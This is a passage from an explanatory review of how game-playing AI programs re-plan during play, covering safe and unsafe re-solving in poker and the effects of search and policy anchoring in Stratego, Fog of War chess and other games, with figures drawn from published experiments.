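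Unsafe re-solving had the most erratic results. It was the best method in the small flop game and nearly the best in the turn game, but in the large flop game it made the 30,000-bucket blueprint almost ten times as exploitable. A poor blueprint doesn't explain this, because unsafe re-solving improved a weaker one in the same game, reducing the exploitability of the 2,000-bucket blueprint from 165.2 to 38.2. The 30,000-bucket blueprint was only a quarter as exploitable as the 2,000-bucket one before re-solving, but ten times as exploitable afterward.

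Brown and Sandholm present this as an example of the method's variability and do not trace the cause. The likely cause, as in Coin Toss, is the assumption that the opponent has followed the blueprint. The program keeps the full benefit of looking at its cards more closely if the re-solved strategy happens to cope with other mixes of hands, but nothing limits how exploitable it becomes if the strategy does not.

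Burch and colleagues had earlier separated this assumption from other sources of error in an experiment on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. They started from an almost perfect equilibrium, discarded the strategy for the second round, and rebuilt it by re-solving. With the safe method, exploitability kept falling towards zero as the solver ran for longer. With an unsafe method, it levelled off at about 0.080 chips per hand, so running the solver for longer would not have removed the remaining error. The safe method took about 0.1% longer to run.

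Burch and colleagues also tried a coarse blueprint, which was exploitable by 0.382 chips per hand because it treated some different face-up cards as the same. Safe re-solving lowered this to between 0.23 and 0.29, while unsafe re-solving left it at 0.39. Against the original blueprint, however, the unsafe strategy won about 0.004 chips per hand more than the safe one, so a developer who tested the two methods only in that matchup would have picked the more exploitable one.

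### Choosing among equally good solutions

The range from 0.23 to 0.29 may arise because the solver returned different equilibria of the gadget game, some better than others in the full game. Kubíček and colleagues give an example in which whether the program is exploitable at all depends on which equilibrium is chosen.

A random draw selects one of three states. Player 1 recognises the first state but can't tell the second from the third. Player 2 recognises the third but can't tell the first from the second. Both players then choose heads or tails. In the second and third states, Player 1 scores one point for a match and nothing otherwise. In the first state, Player 1 scores two points for a match, one for playing heads against tails, and nothing for playing tails against heads. With perfect play, Player 1 averages 7/9 of a point.

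Suppose Player 1's blueprint is correct in the second and third states, where it mixes heads and tails equally, but always chooses tails in the first. Player 2 can choose heads whenever the state might be the first. Player 1 then scores 0 in the first state and averages 1/2 in each of the others, for an overall average of 1/3. The blueprint's exploitability is 7/9 − 1/3 = 4/9. (The paper's text places the mistake in the other two states, but its figures fit this version.)

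In the gadget game, Player 2 can end play and give Player 1 the same poor result as under the blueprint. Player 2 always does this when the state might be the first, because Player 1 could easily do better if play continued. Play therefore never continues from the first state, so any strategy there can be part of an equilibrium. The solver may return the blueprint's "always tails", which has an exploitability of 4/9, or the correct strategy of playing heads two thirds of the time, which has an exploitability of zero.

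Once Player 2 must continue with at least a tiny probability, Player 1 loses a little by playing the first state badly, and the solver chooses heads two thirds of the time. Kubíček and colleagues call the result a gadget game sequential equilibrium. They also propose setting the tiny probabilities in proportion to how often the opponent would arrive with each hand under the blueprint. The program then uses the same prediction of the opponent's hands as unsafe re-solving, but only to choose among strategies that are already safe.

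They tested the refinement on Leduc hold'em, a small version of liar's dice, and a five-card version of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid secretly for prizes with the cards in their hands. For each game they prepared 25 blueprints by stopping a solver at different stages, and 20 more by choosing strategies at random. The refinement cut exploitability by more than 50% in the best cases, often by less, and did not raise it. It improved resolving more than maxmargin, and in Leduc hold'em refined resolving overtook maxmargin.

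Unsafe re-solving again did well with poor blueprints but worse as the blueprints improved. Re-solving with the blueprint's predictions performed at least as well and kept its guarantee. If this holds in larger games, developers would have little reason to accept the risk of unsafe re-solving that Brown and Sandholm observed in the large flop game. Kubíček and colleagues leave full Texas hold'em and Fog of War chess to later work.

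Choosing a different equilibrium cannot help when the safety conditions rule out every good strategy. Suppose rock-paper-scissors is played in sequence, the program moves second without seeing the opponent's choice, and its blueprint always plays rock. The opponent's values against this blueprint are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and −1 for scissors. A safe strategy cannot raise any of these values, so it must beat scissors every time. The program therefore has to keep playing rock, even though it loses every round to an opponent who plays paper.

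### Bets that the blueprint does not include

Re-solving lowered exploitability much more when the opponent chose a bet missing from the blueprint. The older way to handle such a bet, called action translation, is to look up the stored reply to a bet of similar size. Pluribus does this with some first-round bets.

Translation lets an opponent choose bets for which the stored reply is wrong. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips in the last round, and the program has stored replies only for bets of 50 and 100. Against a bet of 100 it folds half the time, so a bluff breaks even, winning 100 chips half the time and losing 100 the other half. If the opponent bets 75 and the program treats this as 100, it still folds half the time, and each bluff earns 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 75 = 12.5 chips on average.

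Treating the bet as 50 causes the opposite error. The program folds too rarely, a third of the time instead of the correct three times in seven for a bet of 75. An opponent with an unbeatable hand can then bet 75 and be called two thirds of the time, winning an average of 50 chips on top of the pot. If the program folded at the correct rate, that average would be about 43.

Better translation methods pick randomly between the two known bets, which can bring the folding rate close to the right level. But if more rounds remain, the program keeps playing a stored strategy for a pot of the wrong size.

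Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability in a version of flop hold'em that allowed bets of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 times the pot. They gave one player a strategy without the 0.75 bet and let the opponent use all three. They did not group any cards, so the missing bet was the only simplification. With a leading form of randomised translation, the player was exploitable by 1,465 mbb/h. With reach-maxmargin, the player solved a new subgame each time the opponent made the missing bet, and its exploitability fell to 119 mbb/h. They call this nested subgame solving because a later bet missing from the strategy leads to another re-solve inside the first.

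Whether to re-solve mattered far more than which method was used. Exploitability was 122 with Maxmargin without gifts, 148 with unsafe re-solving and 150 with the method called "resolving". All the safe methods used estimated payoffs for terminating, so none was guaranteed to be no more exploitable than the blueprint.

Unsafe re-solving also required more computation. It needs the probability that the opponent would make the bet with each hand, which a blueprint that omits the bet doesn't contain. The program therefore has to go back to before the bet, add the bet to the opponent's options, and solve from there. If the opponent's first action of the game is off-tree, this means solving the whole game again.

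### When a stored strategy is enough

Limit hold'em has neither of these problems. The rules fix the size of every bet, so an opponent cannot make one that the stored strategy doesn't cover. With enough storage, a program can also keep a separate entry for every hand. Bowling, Burch and colleagues computed such a strategy for the two-player game in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved*, and their program Cepheus plays it. The computation took 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each, or about 900 core-years, and used 10.9 terabytes of disk space.

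The stored strategy is exploitable by 0.986 mbb/h. Bowling and colleagues calculated this exactly, with a method that uses regularities in the game to speed up the search for a best response. To judge whether so small a loss matters, they imagined a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That comes to about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, so luck could hide an average advantage of up to

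(1.64 × 5) / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.00105 big blinds,

or about 1 mbb/h, at the 95% confidence level. After a lifetime of flawless play, the opponent still could not be sure of having an edge. Bowling and colleagues therefore call the game "essentially weakly solved".

Re-solving during play could reduce Cepheus's worst-case loss by less than 1 mbb/h. A program with less storage might still re-solve to save space, but it would gain almost no protection from exploitation. A fixed policy is enough because the designers could list and solve every situation in advance. Limit hold'em has about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, a tiny fraction of the number in no-limit hold'em.

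### Testing programs for the full no-limit game

Nobody can calculate exact exploitability for full no-limit hold'em either. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) instead built an approximate attacker called local best response. The attacker can look up how likely the tested program is to take each action with each hand. It starts by treating all the program's possible hands as equally likely, then updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each action. If the program would make a certain bet twice as often with a pair of aces as with a pair of nines, seeing that bet doubles the probability of aces relative to nines.

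The attacker then compares its own options by assuming that nobody will bet again after its next action. For a bet or raise of size *a*, it calculates

*f* × pot + (1 − *f*) × [*w* × (pot + *a*) − (1 − *w*) × (*c* + *a*)],

where *f* is the probability that the program folds, *w* is the attacker's chance of winning if the program calls, and *c* is what the attacker must pay to match the previous bet. It picks the option with the highest value, or folds if none is positive.

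Lisý and Bowling used it on entrants in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. These programs grouped cards into buckets, stored a strategy for a few bet sizes, and translated all other bets into those sizes. They also tested a bot that didn't group cards but stored a strategy only for pot-sized and all-in bets. Moravčík and colleagues later ran the same attacker against DeepStack. The table shows the attacker's average winnings in mbb/h; negative numbers mean it lost.

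| Program | Attacker only calls or folds | Attacker may also bet the pot or all-in, late rounds | Attacker has 56 bet sizes, late rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Bot without card buckets | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 |

A player who folded every hand would lose 750 mbb/h, and each of the three competition programs could lose at least four times that much. Their results against one another did not show this. Slumbot lost to the 2016 winner by only about 12 mbb/h, and it beat Act1 in the competition even though Act1 was less exploitable.

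Schmid attributes these losses to translation, but Lisý and Bowling's results suggest that card buckets caused more of them. The attacker still won 4,789 mbb/h when it used only bet sizes already in Hyperborean's abstraction, which need no translation. Translation can also cause large losses by itself, as the bot without card buckets shows. A full best response restricted to that bot's own bet sizes could win only 90 mbb/h, while the simple attacker won 2,403 once it could use other sizes. Randomised translation reduced this only to about 1,981.

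All these figures are lower bounds, and a true best response may win far more. Lisý and Bowling tested their attacker against a player who always calls, which loses about 50 big blinds per hand to a best response. The attacker won only 34 when it could bet in every round, because it went all-in as soon as it was slightly ahead, but it won 49 when it had to wait until the last two rounds. Extra options can hurt a short-sighted attacker like this one. With 56 bet sizes available from the first round, it won 763 milli-big-blinds per hand from Slumbot, about a fifth of what it won with the same bets in the late rounds only.

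DeepStack has no blueprint for the whole game. It re-solves before every action, using only the probability that it holds each possible hand and a limit on what the opponent may earn with each of theirs. A neural network estimates the outcome of play beyond the point where the search stops. Since each re-solve starts from the actual pot and cards, the program never has to match the opponent's bet to a size it has already solved. An attacker can still test it, because the same situation always produces the same action probabilities.

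Moravčík and colleagues prove that the exploitability of this method is less than

*k*<sub>1</sub>ε + *k*<sub>2</sub>/√*T*,

where ε is the largest error in the network's estimates, *T* is the number of solving steps, and *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> are constants that depend on the game. But DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes in each search so that it can act within seconds, and the proof does not cover that shortcut. Its exploitability in actual play is therefore unknown.

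The attacker lost at least 383 mbb/h to DeepStack in the settings shown, and Moravčík and colleagues conclude that finding DeepStack's flaws would take a more sophisticated search. This loss is weaker evidence than a win would have been, because the attacker can lose to a bot that is exploitable. It lost 536 mbb/h to the bot without card buckets when limited to that bot's bet sizes, although a true best response with the same bets would have won 90.

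## How much has re-planning added in play against experts?

In games too large for exact measurements of exploitability, developers usually test their programs in matches against strong players. A match measures the strength of the whole program, so to find out how much re-planning contributes, developers also have to test the program with search switched off, and only some have done so.

The table compares five programs that have beaten experts.

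| Program and game | Stored before play | Computed during play | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus, two-player no-limit hold'em | Blueprint, detailed for the first two betting rounds and coarse for the last two | A new strategy from the third round to the end of the hand | Won 147 mbb/h over 120,000 hands | 100 processors during play |
| DeepStack, two-player no-limit hold'em | Neural networks that estimate how a hand will turn out | A new strategy before every action | Beat professionals who did not specialise in the two-player game | Solving huge numbers of subgames to train the networks |
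| Pluribus, six-player no-limit hold'em | Blueprint | A new strategy for a limited distance ahead, usually from the second round | Won 48 mbb/h over 10,000 hands | About $144 for the blueprint, two processors during play |
| Obscuro, Fog of War chess | No strategy, only an ordinary chess program's evaluation of positions | A new strategy before every move | Won 16 and lost 4 against the top-ranked player | Consumer hardware |
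| Ataraxos, Stratego | Networks for setting up pieces, moving them and guessing hidden ones | An adjustment to the move network's probabilities before every move | Won 15, lost 1 and drew 4 against a four-time world champion | Under $8,000 for training, 1.26 seconds per move |

### Poker

Libratus's blueprint treats every hand separately in the first two betting rounds. In the third round it groups 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million buckets, and in the fourth it groups 2.4 billion into 1.25 million. Libratus never plays this coarse part of the strategy, using it only to estimate what each of the opponent's hands is worth. It then solves the rest of the hand afresh without buckets. The first re-solve in the third round is unsafe, and all later ones are safe.

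In January 2017, Libratus beat four professionals who specialise in two-player no-limit poker by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The result does not isolate the effect of re-solving, because the professionals never played against the blueprint alone and Libratus also extended its blueprint overnight during the match. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm do compare play with and without re-solving, but against Baby Tartanian8, their earlier program, which won the 2016 computer poker competition.

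| Version of Libratus | Winnings against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/h, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint without its rarest actions | 18 ± 21 |
| Re-solving, betting only amounts that Baby Tartanian8 had stored | 59 ± 28 |
| Re-solving, betting any amount | 63 ± 28 |

Re-solving therefore added about 71 mbb/h to the blueprint, with a margin of error of about 32 if we treat the two matches as independent. This gain is large compared with the 12 and 24 mbb/h by which Baby Tartanian8 had beaten its two closest rivals. Baby Tartanian8 rounds unfamiliar bets to amounts it has stored, which can lose it chips, but this doesn't explain the gain, because Libratus won nearly as much when it made only familiar bets (third row).

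DeepStack re-solves before every action, so it can work out a reply to an unusual early bet that Libratus would normally round to a stored amount. The neural network that keeps these early searches short took a lot of computation to train, because the value of a poker position depends on which hands each player is likely to hold. The developers had to solve a huge number of subgames with different combinations of these probabilities. Brown and Sandholm, who built a rival program, point out that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs head to head. DeepStack also has no blueprint that could be tested on its own, without re-solving.

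Pluribus needed a way to look ahead with less computation, because subgames grow exponentially with the number of players. Brown and Sandholm show in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* why simply stopping the search early doesn't work. Suppose rock-paper-scissors is played in sequence, and a search for Player 1 stops before Player 2's reply and assumes an equilibrium reply. Every choice then seems to be worth zero, so the search may return a strategy of always playing rock.

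Suppose Player 2 can instead choose between always rock, always paper and always scissors at the point where the search stops. Always playing rock is now worth −1 to Player 1, because Player 2 would choose paper. Only an even mixture of the three moves keeps the value at zero, so the search has to find that mixture.

Pluribus uses four such continuation strategies: its blueprint, and versions of the blueprint that fold, call or raise more often. Every player still in the hand chooses one of them where the search stops. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) estimates that limiting the search this way cut computation and memory by a factor of at least 100,000. A search takes between 1 and 33 seconds.

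This method is theoretically sound for two players, but it isn't guaranteed to lead to an equilibrium with six. Pluribus also uses a form of unsafe re-solving, in which it goes back to the start of the current betting round and allows for its opponents having played that round differently than expected. Brown and Sandholm say that this reduces the danger of exploitation, but it does not remove it.

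In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands at a table with five professionals and won an average of 48 mbb/h, with a standard error of 25. In a second experiment, one professional at a time faced five copies of Pluribus, and the copies won an average of 32 mbb/h, with a standard error of 15. Both figures include a statistical correction that removes much of the luck. Brown and Sandholm judged that measuring the contribution of each new technique would cost too much, and they do not say how the blueprint alone would have done against these players.

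### Returns to thinking time in Fog of War chess

Obscuro has no stored strategy to switch off, but its developers could change how long it searches. It lists every position consistent with its observations, usually up to a million, and randomly samples at most a few hundred. From these it builds a tree of possible continuations. Stockfish 14, an ordinary chess program, estimates the value of the tree's final positions. Obscuro extends the tree while solving it for an approximate equilibrium, until its time runs out.

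Obscuro beat the top-ranked human 16 games to 4 in a fast match over two days, which gave the human a night to study the first ten games. Zhang and Sandholm then ran 10,000-game matches between copies of Obscuro, giving one copy twice as long per move as the other.

| Time per move (seconds) | Score of the slower copy | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 against 1/16 | 56.4% | 45 |
| 1/4 against 1/8 | 56.5% | 45 |
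| 1/2 against 1/4 | 56.7% | 47 |
| 1 against 1/2 | 54.0% | 28 |
| 2 against 1 | 53.7% | 26 |
| 4 against 2 | 52.3% | 16 |
| 8 against 4 | 52.4% | 17 |
| 16 against 8 | 52.3% | 16 |

The last column converts each score *s* to the Elo scale used for chess ratings, with the formula 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(*s* / (1 − *s*)). Increasing the program's thinking time 256-fold, from a sixteenth of a second to 16 seconds, adds about 239 points. More than half of this gain comes from the first three doublings, up to half a second. The remaining five doublings add about 102 points.

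A better evaluation of positions improved play about as much as that extra time. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced the Stockfish evaluation in Obscuro with a simple formula based on the pieces left and the squares each player can see, the normal version scored 81.9% against the weakened one, a difference of about 262 Elo points. The weakened version still scored 55% against the best earlier program, which used a less effective search. Obscuro's strength therefore depends on both its search and the chess knowledge that Stockfish's developers had already built up.

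### Stratego

Stratego allows a more direct comparison, because Ataraxos can play with or without search. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks, then tries to capture the other's flag. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and at least one piece leaves the board. More than 10<sup>33</sup> arrangements are possible, compared with 1,326 starting hands in Texas hold'em, so a program cannot re-solve by listing every hidden state.

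Ataraxos samples from the hidden states instead. Before each move, its belief network generates arrangements of the opponent's pieces that fit the game so far. Ataraxos plays out each candidate move from these arrangements, with its move network choosing for both sides. After 40 moves in total, the network estimates who will win. Ataraxos averages these estimates for each move, shifts probability towards the moves with higher averages, and picks its move at random according to the new probabilities.

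Sokota and colleagues designed this shift to work like one more step of training. Training made 8.56 million small adjustments to the move network, each of which affected its play in many positions. The adjustment during play applies only to the current decision, so it can be larger without making the network worse elsewhere. It can also use better estimates, because the program does much more computation on that one position. The search improves play only if it stays reasonably close to the network's policy.

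To measure the benefit, Sokota and colleagues rated several versions by their results against a fixed opponent.

| Simulated continuations | Moves ahead | Seconds per move | Elo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.004 | 2,095 (2,091–2,100) |
| 200 | 10 | 0.26 | 2,169 (2,153–2,186) |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.46 | 2,189 (2,165–2,215) |
| 200 | 40 | 0.50 | 2,189 (2,164–2,216) |
| 1,000 | 40 | 1.26 | 2,218 (2,177–2,266) |

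The full search added 123 Elo points and took about 300 times as long as using the network directly. Searching for a quarter of a second added 74 points. More computation would eventually stop helping, because the search imitates a single training step, which can achieve only so much. Much of the gain also depends on good guesses about the hidden pieces. When the researchers replaced the trained belief network with one that assumed the opponent moved at random, the full search added only 53 points. They caution that Elo is an imperfect measure for Stratego, since random choices can make the gap between two players smaller than their ratings suggest.

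The full version then played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and 15 Dutch ones. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. He received a $1,000 fee, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He won one game and drew four. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program from DeepMind that did not search, won 19 and lost 9 demonstration games at the 2023 championship, where Niemeijer was among the players who beat it. The difference between the two programs' results cannot be attributed to search alone, because Ataraxos also had a better training method, which used about a thirtieth as many practice games as DeepNash's and cost roughly 500 times less.

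Niemeijer played a Barrage Stratego program with and without search when he was the top-ranked Barrage player. In Barrage, each side has eight pieces. Without search, the program won 26 games, lost 21 and drew 3. With search, it won 31, lost 14 and drew 5. Counting a draw as half a win, its score rose from 55% to 67%. Niemeijer did not play the full game against the move network alone, so his games don't provide the same comparison there.

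The conditions of the two series differed in ways that could have affected the result in either direction. The belief network was still in training when the matches began, so the policy without search played first. By the second series, Niemeijer had already seen 50 games against a program that set up its pieces the same way and played in a similar style, which should have helped him. But Sokota and colleagues chose him for the second series because he had lost to the policy by the smallest margin of the three experts it played. If luck had contributed to that result, he would probably have done worse in a second series even against the same policy.

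Fifty games are also too few to measure the 12-point improvement precisely. If we treat the games as independent, its 95% interval runs from about −6 to +30 points. The Barrage result fits the Elo measurements but would be weak evidence by itself. It does show how strong a policy can be without search, since the policy also beat the third- and fourth-ranked players, by 36 wins to 12 and 29 to 17.

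A much larger test used dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which one player, the landlord, competes against two others. Over 10,000 deals, with the two sides swapping roles, the program with search beat the policy alone by an average score of 0.107, with a standard error of 0.012. Against PerfectDou, the best earlier program, the policy alone scored 0.152 and the version with search scored 0.199, so the policy achieved about three quarters of the winning margin without search.

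### Strategy fusion

Search can also play much worse than a trained policy. Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, compared the two in Gin Rummy, a two-player card game. Their trained policies won 66% to 69% of games against a standard search that used no trained network. The best policy took 0.0003 seconds per move, while the search took one to two seconds.

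The search deals out the hidden cards at random, looks for good moves as if that deal were the real one, and repeats this for many deals. Kelidari and colleagues attribute its weakness to an error called strategy fusion, in which a search treats a player as able to act differently in situations the player cannot tell apart.

Suppose a coin lies under a cup, and a player can either take 50 cents or guess how it landed. A correct guess wins $1 and a wrong one loses $1. If a search assumes the coin is heads, the player can win $1 by guessing heads, and if it assumes tails, the player can win $1 by guessing tails. The average of the two results is $1, so the search selects guessing over the 50 cents. But the real player has to make the same guess in both cases, so guessing is worth nothing on average. Simulating more coins would not fix the mistake, because it occurs with each one.

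Kelidari and colleagues also tested the search against a fixed set of expert rules. It won 10% of games with 10 simulated games per move and 26% with 120, still less than the 34% that the best trained policy won. When they let the search see the opponent's cards, it won 85% with 120 simulations. Knowing the hidden cards therefore helps the search a great deal, but because it removes both strategy fusion and the uncertainty about the opponent's hand, the result doesn't show how much of the fair search's weakness comes from strategy fusion. The fair search was still improving at 120 simulations, so more simulations might have narrowed the gap.

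This is evidence against one kind of search, and the experiment did not test whether a better search would improve the trained policies. The stronger programs avoid the error in different ways. Before it acts, Pluribus works out a strategy for every hand it might hold, taking into account that its opponents can't tell those hands apart. Ataraxos samples hidden pieces, but the network that plays out the rest of the game uses only what each player would know. Obscuro solves its tree as a game with hidden information, although Stockfish's evaluations beyond the edge of the tree assume that both players can see the whole board.

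### Search in a single-player game

Slay the Spire 2 is a video game in which one player builds a deck of cards to fight a series of enemies. No human opponent can mislead or exploit the program, but the player can't see which cards will come next or what some enemies will do. In *AlphaDefect*, Chen, Yu and Komiyama (2026) trained a separate network for each of the game's six characters and tested it with and without search. Both versions played from the same random seeds, so they started each run under the same conditions and luck affected the comparison less than it would in a match.

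At the highest difficulty, the networks won 62% to 77% of runs without search, depending on the character. Search added 2.7 to 5.8 percentage points. Chen and colleagues had used some of the seeds to choose networks or search settings, so they repeated the comparison for three characters on new seeds, where search added 2.4 to 5.6 points.

The program searches only where a mistake is most likely to lose the run. For three characters, it searches only in the last two fights, and only when the network gives its preferred action a probability below 0.9. It then compares up to four actions with at most 32 simulated continuations. It replaces the network's choice only if another action looks better by more than two standard errors. For the other three characters, it uses a different search in all the major fights.

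Searching more often or for longer made little difference. For one character, extending the search from the last two fights to all the major ones roughly doubled the time per game and added 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. Increasing the number of simulations did not help either. Even a search given the true future gained only about three points more than one without that information. Chen and colleagues therefore suspect that the main limit is the network's estimates of the chance of winning from a given position.

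### Why wins do not measure exploitability

Beating one opponent doesn't limit how much a program could lose to its worst possible opponent, as the heavy losses of the competition poker programs showed. Some changes improve a program's results but also make it easier to exploit.

For example, the second version of Libratus in the earlier table removed the blueprint's rarest actions, which improved its result against Baby Tartanian8 from −8 to 18 mbb/h. Brown and Sandholm write that removing these actions usually helps against programs that do not adapt, but makes the strategy more predictable and therefore more exploitable. The full program did not use this technique in the last two betting rounds. They also report that developers had avoided safe re-solving for three years because it did much worse than unsafe re-solving in matches between programs.

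Obscuro chooses between at most three moves at a time, and often plays the most likely one without randomising. With this rule, it scored 70.2% against a copy that could mix its moves more freely. But the copy could not adapt its strategy to Obscuro's habits, as a person who played it many times might.

Matches against experts are better evidence, because people look for weaknesses. The professionals who played Pluribus could track how each player behaved over 10,000 hands, yet Pluribus's results stayed fairly steady. Brown and Sandholm take this as a sign that nobody found a weakness to exploit. Niemeijer had time between games to plan against Ataraxos and was paid more if he succeeded. But he had only 20 games and, unlike the attacker in the poker tests, could see only the moves Ataraxos chose, not its probabilities.

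## Does staying close to the original policy make re-planning safer?

A search picks actions by their estimated values, and a small error in an estimate can change which action looks best. Anchoring limits the effect of these errors by keeping the new policy near a reference policy, usually the one the program would have used without searching. The program can still shift towards actions that look better, but the penalty increases as it moves further from the reference policy.

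Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, call the reference an anchor policy. Theirs imitated human players, so that search could strengthen a program without making its play less human, but the method works with any anchor. For a single decision, the program chooses the action probabilities π that maximise

Σ π(*a*) *q*(*a*) − λ KL(π ‖ τ),

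where *q*(*a*) is the estimated value of action *a*, τ is the anchor policy and λ is the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence, Σ π(*a*) ln(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)), is zero when the two policies match and grows as π favours actions that τ rarely takes. The solution is

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × e<sup>*q*(*a*)/λ</sup>.

The program multiplies each action's probability under the original policy by a factor that rises with the action's estimated value, then rescales the results to add up to one. An action that the original policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, however high its estimated value.

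### A small error at different penalties

In the coin-matching game, Player 1 scores one point for matching on heads and two for matching on tails. In equilibrium, both players choose heads two thirds of the time. Suppose Player 1's stored policy does this, but Player 1 re-plans with an estimate that Player 2 chooses heads 70% of the time. Heads then seems to be worth 0.70 points and tails 2 × 0.30 = 0.60.

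Under the stored policy, Player 1 chooses heads twice as often as tails. A weak penalty of λ = 0.02 multiplies this 2-to-1 ratio by e<sup>0.10/0.02</sup>, or about 148, so Player 1 chooses heads 99.7% of the time. A strong penalty of λ = 2 multiplies the ratio by only 1.05, which raises the probability of heads from 66.7% to 67.8%.

| Penalty weight λ | Probability of heads | Player 1's average if the estimate is right | Player 1's average if Player 2 always picks tails |
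|---|---|---|---|
| No re-planning | 66.7% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 67.8% | 0.668 | 0.645 |
| 0.2 | 76.7% | 0.677 | 0.465 |
| 0.02 | 99.7% | 0.700 | 0.007 |
| 0 (no anchor) | 100% | 0.700 | 0 |

At every penalty, Player 1 could lose 20 times as much from re-planning as they could gain. A stronger penalty reduces the gain and the loss by the same proportion, because it applies equally to correct and mistaken estimates.

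### Search as one more training step

Anchoring also allows a search to imitate training. Sokota and colleagues call a search update-equivalent to a training method if it produces the same action probabilities as one more round of that training would, whatever the starting policy and situation. The Stratego program Ataraxos searches this way, applying a training-style update to the current decision only. Researchers can judge such a search by whether the training step it imitates improves a policy.

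Sokota and colleagues prove that staying close to the original policy makes re-planning safer in fully cooperative games, where all players receive the same payoff. If the starting policy gives every action some probability and the penalty for departing from it is strong enough, a re-planning step taken by all players simultaneously never lowers their expected payoff.

The penalty is necessary because each player's estimates assume that the others keep their old policies. Suppose two partners score a point if they search different rooms, and each goes to the left room with probability 0.6. They succeed 48% of the time. Each partner estimates that going right is better, since the other usually goes left. If both switch completely, they always meet in the right room and score nothing. If both shift only slightly, to a probability of 0.55 of going left, they succeed 49.5% of the time.

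Sokota and colleagues found the same pattern in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. In a version with seven-card hands, their anchored search raised the average score from 23.66 to 24.28 out of 25, compared with at most 24.18 for earlier search methods. Many of those earlier methods checked after each search whether the new policy beat the blueprint, and usually went back to the blueprint. The anchored search skipped this check. Very small steps away from the blueprint missed improvements, while very large ones could make the team do worse than it would with the blueprint, because the search's estimates no longer matched how the players were acting.

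The proof does not cover two-player zero-sum games, where repeated steps towards higher value can cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who leans towards rock pushes the other towards paper, which pushes the first towards scissors. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) studies magnetic mirror descent, which adds a second penalty for moving away from a fixed policy called the magnet. The magnet often gives every action equal probability, and this penalty damps the cycles.

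The evidence that a search based on this method lowers exploitability comes from experiments. Sokota and colleagues tested such a search on small versions of Hex and noughts and crosses in which players cannot see each other's moves. They started from a blueprint that moved at random, and trained an attacker against it with and without search. On a scale from 0 to 100, search reduced approximate exploitability from 74 to 50 in one game and from 78 to 50 in the other. A random blueprint is easy to improve, so we can learn little from these results about what the search would do to a strong one.

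### Ataraxos without its anchor

Ataraxos uses both penalties in its search. The larger, weighted 0.02, pulls the search towards the trained move network. The smaller, weighted 0.002, pulls it towards a magnet that picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's legal moves at random. The developers varied each weight while keeping everything else the same.

| Penalty towards the network | Penalty towards the magnet | Elo (95% interval) |
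|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 2,095 (2,091–2,100) |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 2,218 (2,177–2,266) |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 2,160 (2,124–2,201) |
| 0.02 | 0 | 2,174 (2,138–2,215) |
| 0 | 0.002 | 1,733 (1,701–1,761) |

Without the penalty for departing from the network's policy, search made Ataraxos much weaker than it was with no search. With the normal search, Ataraxos was 123 Elo points stronger than the network alone, which corresponds to an expected score of about 67% against it. Without the penalty, it was 362 points weaker, which corresponds to an expected score of about 11%.

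These percentages are converted from ratings, which Sokota and colleagues warn can overstate gaps in Stratego, so the real scores might be closer to 50%.

Sokota and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting. The search tests every move against the network's own play, so an unanchored search can settle on moves that exploit this network's peculiarities but fail against opponents who play differently. If this explanation is right, the unanchored search might score better than 11% against the network itself.

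The experiment removed most of the damping along with the pull towards the network. Suppose one move looks better than another by 0.01, on a scale where a loss is −1 and a win is 1. With both penalties, the search multiplies the ratio of the better move's probability to the other's by about 1.6. With only the magnet's penalty, it multiplies the ratio by about 148, and it starts from the magnet's nearly random choice instead of the network's trained one. The ablation shows that Ataraxos needs an anchor of some strength, but the developers report no results for weights between 0 and 0.02, so the weight at which search becomes harmful is unknown.

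The ratings also measure strength against one opponent, not exploitability. Training uses similar penalties that weaken over time. When the developers weakened them too quickly, the network improved fast at first, but its play then lost variety. After that, it learned little and was often easy to exploit.

### Bounds for a longer search

Ataraxos makes only one training-style update per move. Kubicek and colleagues instead keep training the network on the subgame it has reached for as long as time allows, with a penalty for leaving a reference that stays fixed throughout. They prove two bounds for two-player zero-sum games. The first limits how far the strategies can move:

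KL(π<sub>1</sub><sup>η</sup> ‖ π<sub>1</sub><sup>M</sup>) + KL(π<sub>2</sub><sup>η</sup> ‖ π<sub>2</sub><sup>M</sup>) ≤ ε/η.

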